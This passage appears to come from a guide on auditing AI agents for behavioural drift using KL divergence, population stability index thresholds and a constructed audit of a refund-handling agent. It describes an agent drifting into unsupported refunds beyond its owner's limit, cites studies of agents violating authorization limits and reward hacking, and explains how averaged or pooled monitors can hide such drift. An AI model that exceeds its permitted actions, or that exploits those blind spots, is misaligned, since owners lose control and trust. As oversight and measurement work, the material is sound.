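*MMLA* states its bound for one fixed history and warns that a KL limit measured in some situations does not control behaviour in others, or the side effects of tool calls. It also notes that a small harmful change is still harmful. A threshold limits how much an outcome can get worse, so the owner has to be willing to accept that much deterioration.

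### What an average promises about rare actions

Pinsker's inequality is much too loose for rare actions. At 0.01 nats it allows any action to become 7.1 percentage points more likely, so an action that the reference policy took once in 10,000 decisions could rise to about 7%. A sharper limit comes from sorting everything the agent might do into two categories, "takes this action" and "does anything else", since grouping never increases the divergence. If q is the action's reference probability and p its current one, then

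$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \delta$$

The largest p that satisfies this is the highest probability the action can currently have. A policy that raises this action to p and scales all the others down in proportion reaches that maximum, so δ and q alone can't give a tighter guarantee. For a limit on the forward KL, p and q change places. The table shows the result for a limit of 0.01 nats.

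| Reference probability | Highest current probability, reverse KL | Highest current probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 1.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 1.0% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, and each customer file it deletes costs £10,000. The reference policy deletes one file a month. An agent with a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats could delete 38, raising the expected monthly loss from £10,000 to about £380,000. If the forward KL were 0.01 nats instead, the agent could delete 105.

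The forward KL gives the weaker guarantee because the reference policy hardly ever took the action. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that a new behaviour with probability ε raises the forward KL by at most about ε, however unusual the behaviour is. It therefore uses forward KL to monitor forgetting and reverse KL to monitor "invention", such as a model learning to write programs that exit at once. In its analytical example, the old behaviour follows a bell curve and the new one is centred Δ standard deviations away. The reverse KL is then approximately

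$$\varepsilon\left(\ln \varepsilon + \tfrac{\Delta^2}{2} - 1\right)$$

If 5% of replies show the new behaviour and Δ is 6, this gives 0.70 nats, while the forward KL is only 0.05.

These limits also apply only to the average over all situations. If 1% of the agent's decisions concern contracts and its behaviour has changed only in those, an overall reverse KL of 0.01 nats allows 1 nat in the contract decisions. An action with a baseline probability of one in 10,000 could then rise to 15.5% in those decisions.

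A low enough threshold would prevent large increases in the probability of rare actions, but it is usually impractical. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-10,000 action does not double, the reverse KL has to stay below 0.00004 nats. The mismatch between generating and scoring software described earlier was around 0.0005 nats per token, so even for a decision made in a single token, noise of that size would be more than ten times the threshold.

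It is better to monitor severe actions directly, with a separate limit for each. Counting them is slow. If an action's true rate is still one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 100,000 decisions for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below two in 10,000. An auditor with log-probabilities can do better by averaging the probability of the relevant tool call across situations, without waiting for the agent to make the call. This probability has to include every wording that would produce the same call.

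Another option is to limit the largest probability ratio. If no action has become more than twice as likely in any situation, then no event has become more than twice as likely in the same situations, however rare it was. A small KL doesn't guarantee that this limit holds, and a policy within the limit can still have a reverse KL of up to 0.69 nats. The auditor can check the limit only for actions they can list, such as tool names, and only if they know the probabilities of those actions under both policies. The limit is no use for whole replies, because the ratios for each token multiply. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the reply becomes about 145 times as likely.

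A threshold on average KL can therefore limit the total change in behaviour, including changes nobody thought to look for, but it can't guarantee that a rare action is still as rare as it was.

### The population stability index

The best-known cutoffs for drift come from credit scoring. A lender builds a scorecard from past borrowers and later needs to know whether new applicants still resemble them. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* describes the usual measure, the population stability index (PSI), which compares the present mix of people with the mix when the lender developed the scorecard. If p and q are the shares in each category,

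$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a significant change that requires action. These numbers seem to come from industry habit. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed changes. Credit scoring has a similar convention for information value, which applies the same formula to good and bad borrowers to measure how well a feature separates them. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Real World Data Science, 2026) gives the cutoffs as 0.02 for weak, 0.10 for medium and 0.30 for strong.

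The PSI convention works poorly for the office agent. When the agent goes from asking permission 90% of the time to 80%, the PSI is 0.0444 + 0.0367, or 0.081. This counts as little change, although the agent now sends twice as many emails without permission. The rate of asking would have to fall to about 71% before the PSI reached the threshold for action. If the agent starts deleting files in 1% of situations instead of one in a million, the PSI is 0.092, which also counts as little change.

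Yurdakul and Naranjo (2021) showed, as Ba explains, that when nothing has changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows the chi-squared distribution used earlier for counted actions, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. This gives a statistical cutoff for no change, which Ba reproduces for ten categories. The last two columns of the table use the same approximation to show how often an unchanged policy would exceed the customary cutoffs.

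| Size of each sample | 95% cutoff for PSI | Unchanged policy exceeds 0.10 | Unchanged policy exceeds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.338 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.169 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.085 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 100 decisions in each sample, most unchanged agents exceed the customary PSI cutoff of 0.10. With 1,000, a PSI of 0.08 falls below the cutoff even though it is more than twice what chance would plausibly produce. The calibrated cutoff fixes both problems, but it only shows whether a change is detectable, so the auditor still needs a threshold based on consequences.

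Some auditors may also miscalibrate the threshold by using the simpler formula for a known reference, which leaves out 1/n, when the reference is really another sample. In Ba's simulations with five categories and equal sample sizes, this mistake raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to about 32%.

Ba also offers general bands for a divergence in nats: below 0.01 is negligible, up to 0.05 small, up to 0.10 moderate, up to 0.20 noticeable, and anything higher large. The paper presents them as orders of magnitude and does not derive them. By these bands, the fall in asking from 90% to 80% is small. In one example, a shift among five types of customer request, the paper reports a KL of 0.0284 nats, which would be small. Its other figures for the same data imply 0.097, which would be moderate, and recalculating from the published percentages confirms the higher value.

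### Why 0.10 means something different in each unit

A short program in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a threshold of 0.10, but to detect changes in an agent's inputs rather than its behaviour. It compares histograms of what the agent observes, such as network delay, and flags drift when the KL from training data to deployment data exceeds that default. Bista gives no reason for the value. With 290 samples in each period and all 30 histogram bins in use, the upward bias alone is about 0.10, so the program would flag roughly half of the features that had not changed.

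*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses 0.1 nats per token as its limit for "mild policy drift". Its language models ended training at an average of 0.082 nats per token, with a range of 0.071 to 0.093 across eight runs. These figures cover only the correct answers to an information-extraction task, and the paper says that drift on other tasks may be larger. If the office agent drifted by 0.082 nats per token, the divergence over a 500-token reply would be 41 nats.

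The next table shows what a threshold of 0.10 nats would allow the office agent in each unit.

| Unit | What a reverse KL of 0.10 nats allows |
|---|---|
| Token | 50 nats per reply, ten times the drift in the earlier example |
| Permission decision | A fall in asking from 90% to 74% |
| Reply of 500 tokens | 0.0002 nats per token, below the noise from mismatched software |
| Episode of six replies | 0.00003 nats per token, far below that noise |

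A limit of 0.10 per token would let almost anything pass. A limit of 0.10 per episode would flag an unchanged agent whenever the serving and scoring software differ. Dividing a per-reply threshold by the number of tokens only partly solves this, because replies vary in length and drift tends to be concentrated in a few tokens. To borrow a published threshold, an owner needs the same unit, situations, direction of KL and estimator, and a reason to think that the consequences are similar. The KL entry in the OECD-hosted catalogue gives no threshold.

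### Calibrating against past releases

An owner with a release history can set the threshold by comparing the divergence of past releases with their outcomes. The auditor measures each release's KL from one common reference, using the frozen situations and the same estimator throughout, and compares it with the release's evaluation scores, complaints, reversed transactions, and any decision to withdraw it. If harmless releases diverged by up to 3 nats per reply and the two bad ones by 8 and 11, a warning level of around 4 is reasonable.

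This approach suits whole replies, where Pinsker's inequality is no help. It also accounts for most drift being much less harmful than the worst case. However, a calibrated threshold is based on the kinds of change this agent has gone through so far, so it may fail when an update changes the agent in a new way, such as by adding a tool. A threshold from Pinsker's inequality holds for every possible change of a given size.

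Most owners have too few releases to draw a strong conclusion about a threshold. If 12 releases stayed below the proposed threshold and none caused harm, the true rate of harmful releases below it could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An owner would need 59 harmless releases to bring this limit under 5%. The history is also biased, because the owner never deployed the candidates that looked worst. Including rejected candidates in the comparison helps, since the evaluation result that stopped them is a known outcome.

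The auditor can add cases by deliberately altering the agent. For example, one version could have a prompt that discourages asking permission, another could run at a higher temperature, and a third could have extra training on careless replies. The auditor runs each version through the evaluation and measures its KL divergence from the baseline. Harmless alterations show how much drift to expect without damage. Richter and colleagues set their tolerance this way, using changed sampling settings. If a damaging alteration has a lower KL than a harmless one, no KL threshold can separate them, and the auditor needs a different unit or a separate limit on the decision that changed.

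Auditors should set aside some releases to test the threshold, because a threshold chosen to best separate ten releases will nearly always separate those ten well, even if KL is unrelated to harm. The audit plan should record the final threshold's date and the reasoning behind it, so that nobody can raise the threshold after seeing a result they dislike.

### A graded response

A single cutoff can lead to very different responses to two nearly identical results if they fall on opposite sides of it. It is better to use both ends of the confidence interval and set separate limits for severe actions. The owner should agree on how to respond to each possible result before the audit.

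| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The upper limit is below the threshold | Keep the agent running and record the figures |
| The threshold lies between the lower and upper limits | Collect more decisions and postpone any extension of the agent's duties |
| The lower limit is above the threshold | Look for the cause, read a sample of replies and repeat the full evaluation |
| A severe action exceeds its own limit | Restore the reference policy, or require human approval for that action, before investigating |

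The response to drift should be more urgent when the actions involved are harder to reverse. An agent that drafts more emails than before can keep working during an investigation, but one that sends more payments probably should not. A measured divergence far below the usual range also deserves a check, because the audit may have compared the reference policy with itself by mistake.

For a new release, the owner can build these responses into the launch. Bista recommends first running the new policy in "shadow mode", where it receives real inputs but its decisions have no effect, and comparing it with the policy in service. The new policy then handles a small share of the traffic, with strict limits that trigger a return to the old one. Monitoring continues after the full launch. Bista warns that a policy can pass in shadow mode and fail once its decisions take effect, because its actions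 change the situations it faces next. The limits for the partial launch should therefore cover outcomes, such as complaints or reversed payments, as well as KL.

When the agent has to stay within several limits at once, each equivalence test can use the full 5% error rate, because an agent that exceeds one of the limits can pass the audit only if the test for that limit gives a false pass. Repeating the audit, however, raises the chance of a false pass. An agent exactly at the threshold would pass at least one of twelve independent monthly tests 46% of the time, so one pass after several failures is not enough to close an investigation.

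## A worked audit of a refund-handling agent

This constructed case uses round numbers so that a reader can recompute every figure by hand. An online shop has an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The shop's owner approved a release of the agent in March after a full evaluation and has updated it several times since. In September, the owner asks an auditor whether the agent still behaves like the March release.

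### The specification

The auditor writes the plan before seeing any current decisions. The reference is the March release, because the evaluation results are for that release. The unit is one decision, the agent's next action in a logged situation, coded as answer, look up the order, refund, decline, or escalate to a human. A program reads the action from the tool log, and no real refunds are issued. The auditor draws 4,000 situations at random from August's logs and then freezes them. In 3,800 (95%) the customer has a routine query, and in 200 (5%) the customer demands a refund without proof of purchase.

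The current release makes one decision in each situation. The March release makes 50, which gives 10,000 decisions even in the smaller group, so the auditor can treat the March release's probabilities as known. The owner allows no more than 5% of demands without proof to end in a refund.

Sorting the situations takes judgement, such as deciding whether a blurry photo of a receipt counts as proof. High agreement between labellers is weak evidence that they sort them well. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used three language models to label how an agent's first violation of its limits related to its task. They agreed on 92.4% of the labels, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.045 because the labels were so lopsided. In the refund audit, a labeller who called every situation routine would be right 95% of the time.

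The usual check, comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, can miss this because a sample of 100 situations would contain only about five demands without proof. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this check. The auditor therefore has people check all 200 demands, plus a few hundred routine queries, before either release acts on them.

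| Situation | Action | March release | Current release | Current count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine query | Answer | 60% | 59% | 2,242 |
| Routine query | Look up | 30% | 30% | 1,140 |
| Routine query | Refund | 10% | 11% | 418 |
| Demand without proof | Refund | 2% | 20% | 40 |
| Demand without proof | Decline | 60% | 50% | 100 |
| Demand without proof | Escalate | 38% | 30% | 60 |

### One change, four figures

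For routine queries, the reverse KL is

$$0.59\ln\tfrac{0.59}{0.60} + 0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.30} + 0.11\ln\tfrac{0.11}{0.10} = -0.0099 + 0 + 0.0105 = 0.0006 \text{ nats}$$

For refund demands without proof, it is

$$0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.02} + 0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.60} + 0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.38} = 0.4605 - 0.0912 - 0.0709 = 0.298 \text{ nats}$$

Weighting the two groups by their share of traffic gives the average:

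$$0.95 \times 0.00057 + 0.05 \times 0.2984 = 0.0155 \text{ nats}$$

The smaller group supplies more than 96% of this average, but a reader who sees only 0.0155 has no way of knowing that.

An auditor who ignores the groups and counts all the actions together gets a lower figure still. Answers go from 57% of all decisions to 56.05%, refunds from 9.6% to 11.45%, declines from 3% to 2.5% and escalations from 1.9% to 1.5%, while look-ups stay at 28.5%. The pooled reverse KL is

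$$-0.0094 + 0.0202 - 0.0046 - 0.0035 + 0 = 0.0027 \text{ nats}$$

The pooled divergence is about a sixth of the average and less than 1% of the divergence in the smaller group. By the chain rule, the other 0.0128 nats of the average come entirely from a change in who receives refunds, because refunding is the only action that occurs in both groups. In March, one refund in 96 went to a customer without proof, and now about one in 11 does. This change doesn't appear in the pooled count, which combines refunds from both groups.

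Pooling could have hidden the change completely. Suppose the agent had also become stricter with routine customers, refunding 9.05% of them instead of 10% and answering the rest. Refunds would still be 9.6% of all decisions, and the pooled divergence would be 0.0010 nats, below the no-change cutoff for 4,000 decisions.

Other kinds of drift monitoring have the same weakness. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) added noise to chosen subgroups of artificial data and found that common detectors detected the change only when the subgroup was a large fraction of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) tested a method that monitors many subgroups separately, and found that it detected drift in small subgroups better than global detectors, which monitor the data as a whole. On one dataset, two of the global detectors missed fewer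 changes than this method but raised far more false alarms.

Such a search might have found the demands without proof even if nobody had thought to separate them, but the auditor would have to confirm any finding on new decisions.

### Checking the figures against sampling error

The next table gives the upward bias of each estimate, (K − 1)/(2n) as before, and the 95% no-change cutoff. The number of possible actions, K, is three for each group and five for the pooled count. The average has the same bias and cutoff as the pooled count because both have four degrees of freedom, with each group contributing two to the average.

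| Comparison | Decisions | Reverse KL | Bias | No-change cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine queries | 3,800 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| Demands without proof | 200 | 0.298 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Weighted average | 4,000 | 0.0155 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
| All actions pooled | 4,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |

The audit detected a change everywhere except in routine queries. The cutoff for the smaller group is approximate, because we would expect the March release to make only four refunds there. This hardly matters, since the estimate is 20 times the cutoff. The chance of the March release making 40 or more refunds in 200 such demands is far below one in a billion.

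The routine result is borderline. A test on refunds alone, with 418 observed against an expected 380, would have narrowly detected a change, since an unchanged agent would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time. But the plan specified a test on all three actions, so the auditor reports "not detected" and includes the refund count beside it.

Besides chance, a change in the test copy of the order system since the March release made its 50 runs could also explain the change in the smaller group. The auditor therefore reruns the March release on the 200 demands, on the same servers and the same day as the current release. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes this kind of baseline check as a prerequisite for testing any way of stabilising a model. The March release refunds 5, declines 118 and escalates 77, a divergence of 0.0007 nats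 from its earlier probabilities, so it still behaves as it did.

Sorting queries into the wrong groups would make the change look smaller. If 1% of the routine queries had ended up in the group without proof, that group's refund rate would appear to rise from 3.3% under the baseline to 18.6%. The divergence over whether the agent refunds would then be 0.18 nats instead of 0.298.

### The threshold and the two verdicts

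The March release refunded 2% of demands without proof, and the owner will accept 5%. Treating everything else the agent might do as one category gives the threshold:

$$0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.02} + 0.95\ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.98} = 0.0458 - 0.0295 = 0.0163 \text{ nats}$$

By the single-event bound, a policy with a reverse KL below 0.0163 in this group cannot be refunding more than 5% of the demands.

The average of 0.0155 nats is under the threshold of 0.0163, so an audit that compared only these two numbers would pass an agent that makes unsupported refunds at four times the owner's limit. A strict equivalence test would not pass it yet, because the 95% upper limit on the average is about 0.021. With the same percentages in 210,000 decisions, that upper limit would also fall below the threshold, and the stricter test would wrongly pass the agent too.

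The mistake is to apply a threshold for one group to an average in which that group counts for 5%. If routine behaviour had not changed, the average would stay under 0.0163 nats until the agent was refunding 21% of demands made without proof. To protect the 5% limit on refunding those demands, the threshold for the average would have to be 0.05 × 0.0163 = 0.0008 nats. This is below the no-change cutoff of 0.0012, so 4,000 decisions are too few to test it. The pooled figure is only a sixth of the 0.0163 threshold, so it passes even more easily than the average.

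The divergence on demands without proof is about 18 times the threshold. The 95% interval for their refund rate runs from 14.7% to 26.2%, and even the low end implies a divergence of 0.175 nats, more than ten times the threshold.

The KL can exceed the threshold even if the agent has not broken the refund limit. If the current release still refunded 2% of these demands but declined 50% and escalated 48%, the divergence would be 0.021 nats, which is also above the threshold, although the agent would only be asking for more human help. The refund rate shows whether the agent has broken the limit here, and the auditor should always report it next to the KL.

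The threshold can't be used for routine queries either. Their reference refund rate is higher, so the same threshold would allow the rate to rise from 10% to almost 16%.

### Writing up the finding

US government auditors build a finding from four parts, which the Government Accountability Office's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* names as criteria, condition, cause and effect. The criterion here is the 5% limit, and the condition is a refund rate of 20%. The effect is 36 more unsupported refunds per 4,000 decisions than the March release would be expected to make, which costs £1,800 if the average refund is £50. The cause is still unknown.

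The current release has drifted beyond the owner's limit for refund demands made without proof. From today, a human should approve every refund in that group. The auditor tells the owner now, before finding the cause, because GAO points out that early communication lets managers take corrective action promptly.

The auditor gives no verdict on routine queries because the owner never set a limit for them. They account for 38 extra refunds, slightly more than the demands without proof do. Some or all of the 38 may be legitimate or due to chance. The auditor recommends setting a limit before the next audit.

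### Looking for the cause

Of the 0.298 nats, all but 0.0003 comes from the choice between refunding and not refunding. When the agent doesn't refund, it declines 62.5% of the time, compared with 61% in March. The new refunds have therefore reduced declines and escalations by almost the same proportion, so whatever changed probably acts on refunding itself. A change that only made the agent reluctant to escalate cases to people would have reduced escalations and left declines alone.

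The easiest next check is to read the 40 cases. The agent may have misread an order record, or it may have recognised that there was no proof and issued the refund anyway to close the complaint. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, the judges classed 85.4% of first violations as steps that advanced the task, with no competing evidence of an error. But their agreement on the reasons for failure was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.085), so it would be better to have people read these cases than to ask a model for explanations.

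The auditor then undoes the changes in the release log. Suppose there were two, a new model version and a prompt line about resolving complaints quickly. Fifty demands per version of the agent are enough for a first look. A version that refunds 2% of the time will very rarely grant five or more refunds, and one that refunds 20% of the time will grant fewer than five only about 2% of the time.

The auditor should test all four combinations of old and new model and prompt. If the new model alone gave 5% and the new prompt alone gave 5%, undoing either change would seem to fix the problem, but neither alone would explain the 20%. There is some evidence that such effects often roughly add up. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) placed combinations of a model and its harness (the software around it) on a map, using the probabilities each combination gave to actions in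 the same logged episodes. The shifts caused by separate harness components approximately added up, though the accuracy varied between components and environments.

If the agent keeps notes about past customers, one of those notes may be responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses paired runs to isolate the effect of a single memory on an agent's next action. It counts a change in the tool, its arguments or the structure of the plan as "action drift", and separately measures the consequences for security and the task. The auditor would run the refund agent on the same demand with and without the note, and check whether it still issues the refund when the note is missing.

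A serving fault is also possible, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that aggregate results may barely show it. Running the current release on the servers used for the March evaluation would test for such a fault. GAO advises auditors to ask whether the evidence makes a convincing case that the stated cause is the key factor.

### What the report has to contain

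There is no settled format for a report like this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and to keep full logs, because summary statistics are not enough. Its guide is mainly about testing what models can do, but the network says many of the practices also apply to agents.

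The report also has to state which refund rate its uncertainty interval describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of a system's performance. Here, the two notions are the refund rate for these 200 demands and the rate for all such demands. The interval of 14.7% to 26.2% is for all such demands, because the auditor drew the situations at random and took one decision from each.

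For the evidence as a whole, GAO's *Requirements* asks for enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. In this case, that person should be able to rerun the audit. A model report could read:

On 21 September 2026 we compared release 3.4 of the refund agent with release 3.1, which the owner approved on 4 March after a full evaluation. We drew 4,000 situations at random from the August logs and froze them with all earlier messages and tool results. Before either release acted, people confirmed the 200 situations in which a customer demanded a refund without proof of purchase. Each release ran with its own model version, prompt, tools and filters at temperature 0.7 on the shop's production servers, with test copies of the order and payment systems. We compared the next action, which code version 8f3c2a1 classifies from the tool log as answer, look up, refund,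 decline or escalate. Release 3.4 made one decision per situation, and release 3.1 made 50, which we used as the reference probabilities. We computed the plug-in estimate of KL(3.4‖3.1) in nats, without smoothing or bias correction; within each group, both releases took the same set of actions. The estimate was 0.0006 for the 3,800 routine queries (no-change cutoff 0.0008) and 0.298 for the 200 demands without proof (cutoff 0.015). KL(3.1‖3.4) was 0.0006 and 0.153 respectively. The traffic-weighted average of KL(3.4‖3.1) was 0.0155, which should not be used to judge either group. Release 3.4 granted 20% of the demands without proof (95% interval 14.7% to 26.2%), against 2% for release 3.1, which granted 5 of the 200 when we reran it the same day. The owner's limit is 5%, which corresponds to 0.0163 nats, so release 3.4 fails in this group. We reached no verdict on routine queries because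 the owner has set no limit for them. We have not established the cause of the change, and we did not test what either release does after its next action. The archive holds the situations, labels, labelling instructions, both release packages, all logs, the code and the dated audit plan.
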